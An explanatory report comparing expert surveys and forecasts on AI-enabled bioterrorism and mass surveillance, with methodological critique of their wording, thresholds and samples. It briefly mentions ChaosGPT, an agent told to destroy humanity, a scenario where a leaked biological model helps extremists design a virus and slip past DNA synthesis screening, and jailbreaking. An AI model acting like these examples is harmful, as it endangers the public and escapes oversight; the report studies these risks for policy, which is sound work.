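# Expert disagreement over catastrophic misuse of AI: bioterrorism, mass surveillance and international cooperation

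## What exactly do the experts disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can answer scientific questions, write software and analyze more text, video and location data than any human staff could read. Misuse of AI means that a person, group or state deliberately uses it to cause harm. Misuse is catastrophic if it causes roughly 100,000 deaths or more, although individual studies use other thresholds. The discussion centers on biological attacks and mass surveillance, which is the monitoring of all or much of a population rather than named suspects. Experts differ widely on how worrying each of these is. Some of them really disagree, but some of the difference arises because they interpret the same wording as different questions.

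### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

AI could also contribute to a disaster that nobody wanted. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the possible causes of catastrophe into four groups. In malicious use, somebody intends the harm. In an AI race, rival companies or armed forces rush unsafe systems into use because each fears falling behind, and the outcome suits none of them. Organisational risks are accidents, such as a developer leaking a dangerous model. Rogue AIs pursue goals that their makers did not want and cannot correct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

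Real cases can fall into more than one of these groups. An accidental leak may arm a terrorist, and a person may deliberately tell an AI system to escape control. In 2023 someone gave an autonomous program called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It collected information about nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but got no further.

The overlap also affects the numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study. In this type of survey, experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The researchers separated "weapons and cyberattacks" from "dangerous capabilities", but conceded that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The first category also includes malware and autonomous weapons, so its score cannot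 serve as an estimate of the risk of epidemics.

### The two scenarios

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a bioterrorism scenario in which an extremist group has tried for years to engineer a virus but has failed for lack of expertise. Then a company's biological AI model leaks onto the internet. The model gives the group a design and instructions, and helps it get around the checks on raw materials. One such check is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order examine both the order and the customer. The virus spreads for months and infects millions before anyone detects it. Preventing such an attack is a weakest-link problem, because one laboratory that releases a dangerous model, or one supplier that skips the checks, can undo the precautions of all the others.

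In the surveillance scenario, the people misusing AI are those in power. Dictatorships have needed large numbers of police, informers and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could let a much smaller group collect information on a whole population and act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such regimes have often fallen at weak moments, such as a dictator's death, and that AI systems could help a regime survive them. The feared result is lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse.

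Some experts distinguish "top-down" misuse of AI by governments from "bottom-up" misuse by citizens, and think the second could lead to the first. A government afraid of engineered epidemics might monitor everyone and restrict powerful AI to a few trusted groups. Experts who most fear terrorists may therefore support measures that experts who fear governments consider a catastrophe.

### Five questions inside one

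Asking whether a risk is serious involves at least five questions: how likely the event is, how bad it would be, how much of the risk is due to AI, how soon it could happen, and whether it deserves priority over other harms.

Surveys often don't distinguish between some of these. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, repeats a caveat from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers: respondents may have called a scenario concerning because they thought it was likely, disastrous, or both, and the data cannot show which.

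Severity is the easiest of the five to define when the harm is measured in deaths, but the thresholds still differ. Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" as more than 1 million deaths, while a forecasting tournament they use for comparison set the threshold at 800 million and, unsurprisingly, produced much lower probabilities. Because the harm from surveillance isn't naturally measured in deaths, the Delphi study also counted more than $100 billion in losses, or a global authoritarian lock-in, as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If it is, their scale badly underweights the surveillance scenario.

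Estimates also cover different periods. The Delphi panel looked five years ahead, to 2030, while other exercises cover the whole century, so the same person can give a low estimate for one and a high estimate for the other without contradiction. The risks experts rate as most severe may also differ from the ones that concern them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks in the panel's severity ratings, but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most.

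Experts can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether the risk is serious. Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, both believe that the chance of a deliberate epidemic killing 10 million people over the next ten years would be 2% without AI and is 3% with it. Ana says the AI risk is not serious, because there is a 97% chance that no such epidemic happens, two thirds of the risk would exist without AI, and health ministries have to deal with diseases that kill people every year. Ben multiplies the extra percentage point by 10 million deaths, gets 100,000 expected deaths from AI alone, and says no regulator would license any other product with that expected death toll. In a survey, Ben would appear worried and Ana calm, but no experiment could settle their disagreement, because it is about how to judge the risk and not about how large it is.

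### What AI adds, and to whom

Ana and Ben's single percentage point is what specialists call marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what already existed without it. A related term, uplift, means how much better someone does at a task with AI than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group an AI model and another only the internet, then setting both the same task. The task is usually a harmless stand-in, such as growing a low-risk bacterium, because rehearsing the dangerous task could break national law or a weapons treaty.

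How much uplift AI provides depends on who is using it. Much of the argument concerns novices, people without training in laboratory biology. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that someone with a basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Specialists would gain mainly speed and breadth. A state weapons programme might gain least in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more there because the programme already has the staff and equipment to exploit it.

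Large uplift can add little marginal risk. If a chatbot halves the time a novice needs to plan an attack, but the novice still cannot obtain the materials, the added danger may be close to nil. The result can also depend on the baseline, meaning what the model is compared with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out that open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and that the same information is on the internet. Neither side disputes these facts, but researchers could draw opposite conclusions from them. The paper also checked whether seven studies of different kinds of misuse included every step of a full analysis, such as assessing the existing risk, the existing defences and how easily defenders could adapt. Six were incomplete. Their conclusions may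 still be correct, but those studies alone had not shown an added risk.

Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond existing technologies *and existing models*. By that measure, each new release may add very little to the one before, while their combined risk grows large. An expert who judges models one at a time can therefore truthfully report low marginal risk every year.

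Good information might not be enough, and the usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. It matters most in wet labs, where people handle living material and chemicals. The standard example is the failed biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Sandbrink (2023) recounts in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that the cult's lead scientist, a virologist with a doctorate, had written protocols for turning a harmless anthrax strain into a dangerous one but could not make them work.

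Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is physical skill, such as pipetting well, which an AI assistant may do little to teach. The second consists of small adjustments that nobody wrote down but somebody could put into words, and the third is knowledge spread across specialists in different fields. An assistant trained on material from many fields might supply the second and third kinds. Laboratory trials can test how much of a barrier tacit knowledge really is, but experts interpret the trials differently.

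Sandbrink also distinguished two kinds of AI that arguments about bioterrorism often conflate. General chatbots, built on language models that learn from huge amounts of text, can explain, plan and troubleshoot. Their main effect would be to let more people do what experts can already do. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. Their main effect would be to let people who are already skilled make something worse than nature has produced. When Sandbrink wrote, these tools could create only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, researchers had used AI models to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses were viable. No published study had taken an AI-designed new human pathogen from design to experimental proof.

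One expert may say that AI barely helps novices and another that AI makes worse pathogens possible, and both may be right. The distinction is becoming less clear, though, because AI agents can now operate the specialised tools for a user who types in plain language.

### Who counts as an expert

No profession covers every step by which an AI model could be used to kill or subjugate a population. Press reports and surveys use the word "expert" for at least seven groups.

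| Group | Knows at first hand | Usually takes from others |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How AI models learn and where they fail | Laboratory practice, terrorism, policing |
| AI risk specialists | Routes from AI to large-scale harm, and safeguards | Wet-lab work |
| Biologists | What it takes to grow, alter and test living material | The pace of AI, the motives of attackers |
| Biosecurity analysts | Past weapons programmes, public defences | The inner workings of AI models |
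| Forecasters | Turning scattered evidence into probabilities | Most of the subject matter |
| Scholars of surveillance | Law, policing, what states do with data | What future AI will be able to do |
| Company leaders | Unreleased models and internal tests | Laboratory practice, the politics of surveillance |

The best-known forecasters are superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Company leaders have an obvious stake in the answer. People whose careers depend on the risk being large also have a stake, though a less obvious one.

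Even AI experts differ in what they know about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend towards common sub-goals such as self-preservation. AI safety researchers, who broadly accept that idea, were somewhat less familiar than the others with the harder technical concepts of machine learning. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, and its questions concerned loss of control rather than misuse. Still, if people who all work on AI know such different things, a virologist and a scholar of police databases are unlikely to have much knowledge in common.

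### Probability in one dispute, legitimacy in the other

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines what kind of disagreement divides people on AI. The researchers used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts. On whether AI threatens human existence, they disagreed about forecasts and causes. Definitions and values mattered much more in disagreements about AI companions. One guest, for example, accepted another's evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness but disputed whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with only 26% on companionship,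 where the remaining pairs were compatible.

The analysis draws on only one podcast and covers neither bioterrorism nor surveillance, so it offers only an analogy, but the analogy fits well. Hardly anyone doubts that a deliberate epidemic would be a crime and a disaster. Experts disagree about how likely one is and how much AI changes that likelihood, and better evidence could in principle narrow the disagreement.

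Experts disagree about what would count as a surveillance catastrophe and whether a lawful government could cause one, and they have to settle both questions before they can estimate its probability. A government may watch its population legally and with voters' support in order to catch murderers, which some experts call misuse and others call policing. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance under malicious use. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, and their headings for it cover criminal activity and AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but not surveillance. A ruler who sincerely believes that surveillance protects the public might not meet their definition.

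## How worried are AI researchers and AI risk specialists?

Most AI researchers say that bioterrorism and authoritarian control both deserve serious concern when a survey lists them, but few mention either when asked to name a worry of their own. AI risk specialists who were required to give a probability put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at about one in five, but that estimate covers cyberattacks and every kind of weapon, not just biological ones. These results come from three surveys run between 2023 and 2025, and they conflict less than they seem to because each survey asked a different kind of question.

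### A list of scenarios

AI Impacts, a research organisation in California, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about how fast AI will advance and how it will affect society. Its 2023 survey is now dated, since respondents answered in October 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

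A random subset of 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% did so for worsening economic inequality. Concern was highest about false information, such as deepfakes, at 86%, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79%.

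Neither item quite matches the scenario experts argue about. "Powerful tools" could be malware or drones. A ruler can control people with propaganda and censorship as well as surveillance. The word "authoritarian" also excludes elected governments, so the second figure doesn't show what AI researchers think of surveillance in a democracy.

The question also did not make respondents choose between scenarios. They could give all eleven the highest rating, and each drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of them. The question therefore measured only whether researchers accept that a scenario is serious.

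In the same survey, about 68% of respondents thought that superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, although nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Of the 671 people who answered a question about concerns over future AI risks, 55% thought that those concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so a researcher could give that answer and still be very worried about engineered viruses.

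### An open question

As part of a longer survey, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team wrote to 99,516 authors of AI preprints and analysed 4,260 responses. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, so the opinions in it are more than two years old.

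The open question received 3,718 answers, which the team sorted into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) were among the four most common worries. The categories below are those that might include fears of bioterrorism or surveillance.

| Category | Share of answers | What the team put there |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by members of the public or criminals |
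| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Privacy | 4.0% | AI that compromises or exploits private information |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few dominant actors controlling AI |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Manipulation | 1.9% | Influencing or controlling people with AI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

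Neither bioweapons nor surveillance has its own category. An answer about an engineered epidemic would probably count as malicious use, along with answers about criminals in general. An answer about a police state could go under privacy, power concentration or manipulation, but not under malicious use, which the team describes as use by the public and criminals, not governments. The coders don't seem to have followed this strictly, since their sample answer for malicious use mentions armed forces and profit-hungry corporations. Malicious use is also hard to tell apart from misuse, for which the sample answer is about a powerful tool in the wrong hands.

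O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, and they present the 3.4% who named existential risk as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and in policy. This is fair as a finding about priorities, but it doesn't show that the other 96.6% think the risk is small. Respondents had room for only one worry, so they could take existential risk seriously and still name something else.

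The UCL survey provides good evidence that the question format affects which risks researchers report. Besides answering an open question, respondents could tick any number of possible negative effects on people's lives from a list. They most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Yet only 4.0% of the same researchers' answers to the open question were about privacy and 1.1% about training data. Security and fraud, the categories nearest to cybercrime, accounted for 1.2% and 0.9%.

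The researchers were also positive about AI overall. In the UCL sample, 87% thought that the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. However, the 87% includes people who see an even balance, and they may expect both large benefits and large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Someone with that view could answer both surveys truthfully and be counted in UCL's 87% and AI Impacts' 73%.

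### Expecting human-level AI

Researchers' expectations about AI's future affect which worry they write down. The UCL team asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable but did not define the term, which roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

About 5% of those who consider AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment (the problem of making AI do what people want) as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. The first group was also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), but much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

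Part of this is arithmetic, because if eight percentage points more of sceptics' answers are about hype, about eight points fewer can be about anything else. A low score for privacy therefore need not mean that they care little about it. The survey asked whether AGI is inevitable, not when it will arrive, so it can't show whether people who expect AGI soon worry more. O'Donovan and colleagues also warn that a difference between two proportions doesn't establish a cause.

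Researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though only 5% of them did. They were also more afraid of existential risk, but the people who want speed may not be the people who are afraid. The team doesn't list malicious use among the differences, which makes sense because people don't need to believe in AGI to think that a terrorist could get useful advice from a chatbot.

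### The quarrel over framing

The UCL team objects to the way AI Impacts asks its questions. They argue that in its 2023 survey AI Impacts treated AI researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future, and gave them no room to describe risk in their own terms. They single out a question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They say this approach reveals very little about how uncertain and varied opinion in the field is.

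O'Donovan and colleagues also refer readers to a 2024 reply by Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts survey, about the methods of both surveys. In their January 2024 paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues had already acknowledged that AI researchers are not known to have any unusual skill at forecasting and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. They argue that somebody has to make educated guesses about AI, that people who know the technology are well placed to contribute, and that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most individual guesses are poor. They also report diversity of opinion. For instance, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

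The strongest evidence for the critics comes from AI Impacts' own tests of wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The format of the task question also mattered. The forecasts reached 50% in 17 years when respondents had to supply a year for a given probability, and in 34 years when they had to supply a probability for a given year.

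The extinction questions have a similar problem. One random group gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by future AI advances. Another gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events.

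All this is a good reason to distrust any single percentage for a rare disaster. It matters less for the 73% figures, because the question behind them didn't ask for a forecast or a probability. But AI Impacts wrote the list, so respondents couldn't have added engineered viruses if it had left them out. UCL's open question has a similar problem, because its team grouped the answers afterwards, and surveillance disappeared from the results at that stage.

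### A probability for 2030

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues collected probability estimates from people who work on AI risk, rather than from AI researchers in general. Panel members needed either at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory, safety organisation or think tank, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The 272 members came from 37 countries. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers twice by November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

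MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the wording. For each risk, panellists had to assume "business as usual", with companies and governments adding no further safeguards against AI risks. They then divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The figures reported in the news are the average number of points given to the catastrophic level.

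The average for "weapons and cyberattacks" was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and the average for "power centralization" was 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%). These fell to 12% and 11% when the panel was asked to assume that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept that description short and admit that panellists may have imagined different policies, so the drop from 21% to 12% isn't an estimate of what any particular law would achieve.

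### Why 21% is not the chance of a bioterror attack

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* put the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI would either acquire the means to make dangerous weapons or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The study supports a much weaker claim, because it groups biological weapons with malware and every other kind of weapon, and it counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

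Panellists rated harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, infrastructure and privacy, and MIT FutureTech explains that they had to go by the worst level reached in any of them. A series of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion and injured nobody would therefore be in the same class as an epidemic that killed two million people. The researchers first set the threshold for financial loss at $10 billion, but raised it after test participants pointed out that some existing harms already cost more than that every year.

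Even a threshold of $100 billion may have been too low to exclude ordinary crime. One panellist wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cause far more than the "$20b per year catastrophic economic impact level", which is $100 billion spread over five years. Someone who reads the scale this way and believes those cost estimates should put nearly all of the 100 points on "catastrophic" without considering biology. Nobody knows how many panellists did so, but Saeri and colleagues print five comments on this category, chosen partly for being representative, and four are about cyberattacks or cybercrime. The fifth, on who is responsible for the risk, mentions "bio and chem tooling" in a list, but none of the five discusses an epidemic.

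The panel wasn't chosen to judge epidemics. Members gave probabilities only for risks they claimed expertise in, and 84 of the 272 claimed expertise in the category of weapons and cyberattacks. A malware analyst and a specialist in biological weapons would both have qualified. A virologist who had never worked on AI would probably not have been on the panel.

The 21% for weapons is an upper limit on the panel's estimate for bioterrorism only if every panellist counted biological attacks in that category. Panellists could equally well have had such attacks in mind when rating "dangerous capabilities", which got 21.5%. Adding the two figures would not solve the problem. In MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the probabilities because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect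 one another.

### Where surveillance appears in the study

The study puts surveillance and propaganda in one category, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Its website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines this as using AI for large disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, or automated censorship and propaganda, with the aim of manipulating politics, opinion and behaviour. A police force that watches a whole city to catch burglars would not fit this definition, because it isn't trying to manipulate anyone's politics.

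This category was not among the five with the highest average severity. With pragmatic mitigations in place, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them. This category was not one of those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. As with weapons, the estimate covers several dangers. The five comments that Saeri and colleagues print are mostly about disinformation and manipulation. One describes the monitoring of American civil servants, but none is about a state watching its entire population.

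The study defined a surveillance catastrophe, which few surveys have done. The top level of its severity scale for privacy is a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". The next level down, "severe", is a collapse of privacy across a society with widespread surveillance. But the study gave panellists no single place to record how likely a surveillance catastrophe is. A panellist who feared a surveillance state could have expressed it under disinformation and surveillance, loss of privacy or power centralization. One panellist raised the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, under a fourth category, discrimination.

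Power centralization is defined as power and resources concentrating among those who own or have access to powerful AI, which leads to unfairly distributed benefits and more inequality. Dictatorship might be the extreme case, but a few very rich companies in a working democracy would fit the definition better. The 18% is therefore a poor substitute for the missing estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship by 2030.

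### How far apart the specialists are

The confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5% shows how precisely the study measured the *average* answer, not the range in which most panellists' answers fell. Individual answers must have varied much more. With about 84 people rating the risk, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points, which is larger than the average. As nobody can go below zero, many of the answers must have been low and some very high. For example, if 63 people said 5% and 21 people said 69%, the average would be 21% and the interval almost the same, even though nobody had put the chance at about one in five.

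Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' typical expectations across the 24 risks were close together, around the middle level of the scale, which for physical harm means between 1 and 99 deaths. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, and they still disagreed after reading one another's comments over three rounds. The researchers think past experience helps with some risks, such as cybercrime. They found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as power centralization.

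So two specialists can agree about what will probably happen but give very different answers to the question about catastrophe. Most policy arguments about misuse concern those worst outcomes, where the panel's average is least representative of its members' views.

All 272 panel members, whatever their field, also saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so the panel clearly favoured these three, but 73% of the specialists still left weapons and cyberattacks off their list. In 2023, 73% of AI researchers called tools such as engineered viruses a substantial or extreme concern. Both figures could be true of the same group, because the researchers were asked whether a danger is serious,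 while the panel was asked which dangers belong in the top three.

### Who replies

Most people invited to take each of the three surveys did not complete it. The response rate was 15% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for UCL. The Delphi team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants joined through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. These rates aren't unusual for surveys of busy professionals. A low response rate doesn't by itself cause bias, but the results would overstate worry if worried people were more likely to respond.

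AI Impacts took the most care to get a representative sample. It described the survey only vaguely in its invitations, so that recipients couldn't decide whether to reply based on the topic, and offered everyone $50, which attracts people without strong feelings about AI risk. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the respondents were unrepresentative and found none that would change the results much. Even if worried researchers had been twice as likely to reply as the others, a majority would still be worried, though the share would fall from 73% to about 57%.

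UCL did not pay respondents, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to take part. Their sample was also 81% male, and women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%). No more than 11% of respondents named any one worry as their main one, so a slightly different mix of respondents could have changed the ranking.

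The problem is worst for the Delphi study, because its participants had already chosen to work on AI risk. They also gave probabilities only for their own specialities, where, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, their concern may be especially high. This kind of selection is hard to avoid, since the people who know most about a risk often entered the field because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that this may have made the probabilities less accurate. In long-range forecasting studies, specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters have.

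## How likely do biosecurity experts and forecasters think a human-caused epidemic is?

In two 2025 surveys of superforecasters and experts in biology and biosecurity, the median estimate was about a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. This figure includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and individual answers varied enormously. Both panels expected the risk to rise if AI became good at certain biological tasks. AI passed a written virology test years earlier than most of the first panel expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory much less than most of the second panel expected.

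### The 2025 forecasts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked for a new estimate for each of thirteen abilities that AI language models might gain. The experts' median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments. Several other abilities had a similar effect. The superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

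Most participants thought AI would not do that well on the test until after 2030. But *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

The experts' estimate is not necessarily 1.5% now. Someone who expects AI to pass a test in the 2030s, and is asked to imagine it passing in early 2026, may also imagine that AI is ahead of schedule in everything else. The higher estimate would then reflect all of that imagined progress, not just the test score. The second panel answered later in 2025, when the o3 result was already public, and its median was again 0.3%. It consisted of different people answering a slightly different question, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but there was no sign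 of a fivefold increase.

The conditional estimates are also rather coarse. The median expert gave 1.25% for a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. This is lower than the 1.5% for a good test score, which is a far less direct danger. The experts evidently thought that much more capable AI would make the risk several times higher, but their medians aren't precise enough to rank one ability against another.

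The researchers also asked about safeguards in the influenza scenario. The experts had to assume that AI companies keep their most advanced models' parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), and that major economies make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. With these safeguards, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it is an opinion about how well the measures would work, and nobody had tested them against a real attacker.

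### A 200-fold spread

For the second survey, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They again asked about 2028, but counted any human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

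Such small percentages are hard to compare, so the table converts them into the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years and the expected deaths per year.

| Yearly risk | Where it comes from | Chance over ten years | Minimum expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Lower end of the middle half, second panel | 0.05% | 5 |
| 0.3% | Median of both panels | 3% | 300 |
| 1% | Upper end of the middle half, second panel | 9.6% | 1,000 |
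| 1.5% | Median expert, if AI matches top virologists | 14% | 1,500 |

The ten-year figures assume that the risk is the same every year. For the median forecaster, the chance of getting through one year without a human-caused epidemic is 99.7%, so the chance of getting through ten is 0.997 to the tenth power, or about 97%. The participants gave estimates only for 2028, so they might not agree with the ten-year figures.

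The last column multiplies the yearly risk by 100,000 deaths, the smallest death toll that meets the threshold. An outbreak that qualified only because of its cost could kill fewer people, but an epidemic could also kill many times more. If it killed 2.5 million, the expected toll would be 125 deaths a year at the lower end of the middle half and 25,000 at the upper end. A health ministry could reasonably ignore an expected toll of 125 deaths a year, but not 25,000.

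Waiting won't help much to show which estimate is right. A decade without a human-caused epidemic is almost certain if the yearly risk is 0.005% and still has a 90% chance if the risk is 1%, so it would be only very weak evidence for the lower estimate.

These figures are far lower than the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, but they aren't directly comparable. The Delphi estimate also covered costly cybercrime, and it was an average, while these figures are medians, which don't reflect how high the highest answers are. In the second survey, a quarter of the panel said at least 1% and another quarter said at least 0.3%, so the average was above 0.3% and may have been much higher.

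### Accidents count too

Parry and colleagues counted both deliberate attacks and accidental releases, such as a leak from a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, as human-caused. They also included attacks in which AI plays no part. The 0.3% should therefore be higher than an estimate of the risk from bioterrorism alone or from AI alone.

Respondents weren't asked how much of the 0.3% is due to accidents. An older forecasting tournament gives a rough idea, though for much smaller events. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports forecasts of how many events will kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. The median superforecaster expected 0.68 laboratory escapes and 2 attacks with biological weapons, and the median biorisk expert expected 0.5 escapes and 3.4 attacks. Accidents therefore made up about a quarter of the superforecasters' total and an eighth of the experts'.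 These shares may differ for epidemics a hundred times as deadly.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

The second survey came about because Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was testing whether AI helps novices do wet-lab work. Before the results were in, the panel predicted what share of novices would complete three core tasks in reconstructing a virus, with and without access to AI models.

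| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the AI group did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial team had also overestimated AI's effect. When it planned the study, it assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

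Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst. This is true of the success rates, which depend on both how good novices are and how much AI helps them. The two groups hardly differed on how much AI would help, with the virologists' medians implying an increase of 10 percentage points and the superforecasters' implying 8. But the virologists badly overestimated novices, expecting nearly a third to succeed without AI. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and with only 17 virologists, the ranking could be partly luck.

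### What the result changed

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial argues that the result suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from AI's scores on written tests.

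The panel's estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, although it had overestimated AI's success rate fivefold. The trial tested novices using AI models from mid-2025, while the forecast was about 2028 and included skilled attackers, states and accidents. Anyone who thought novices contribute little to the risk therefore had no reason to change their estimate much.

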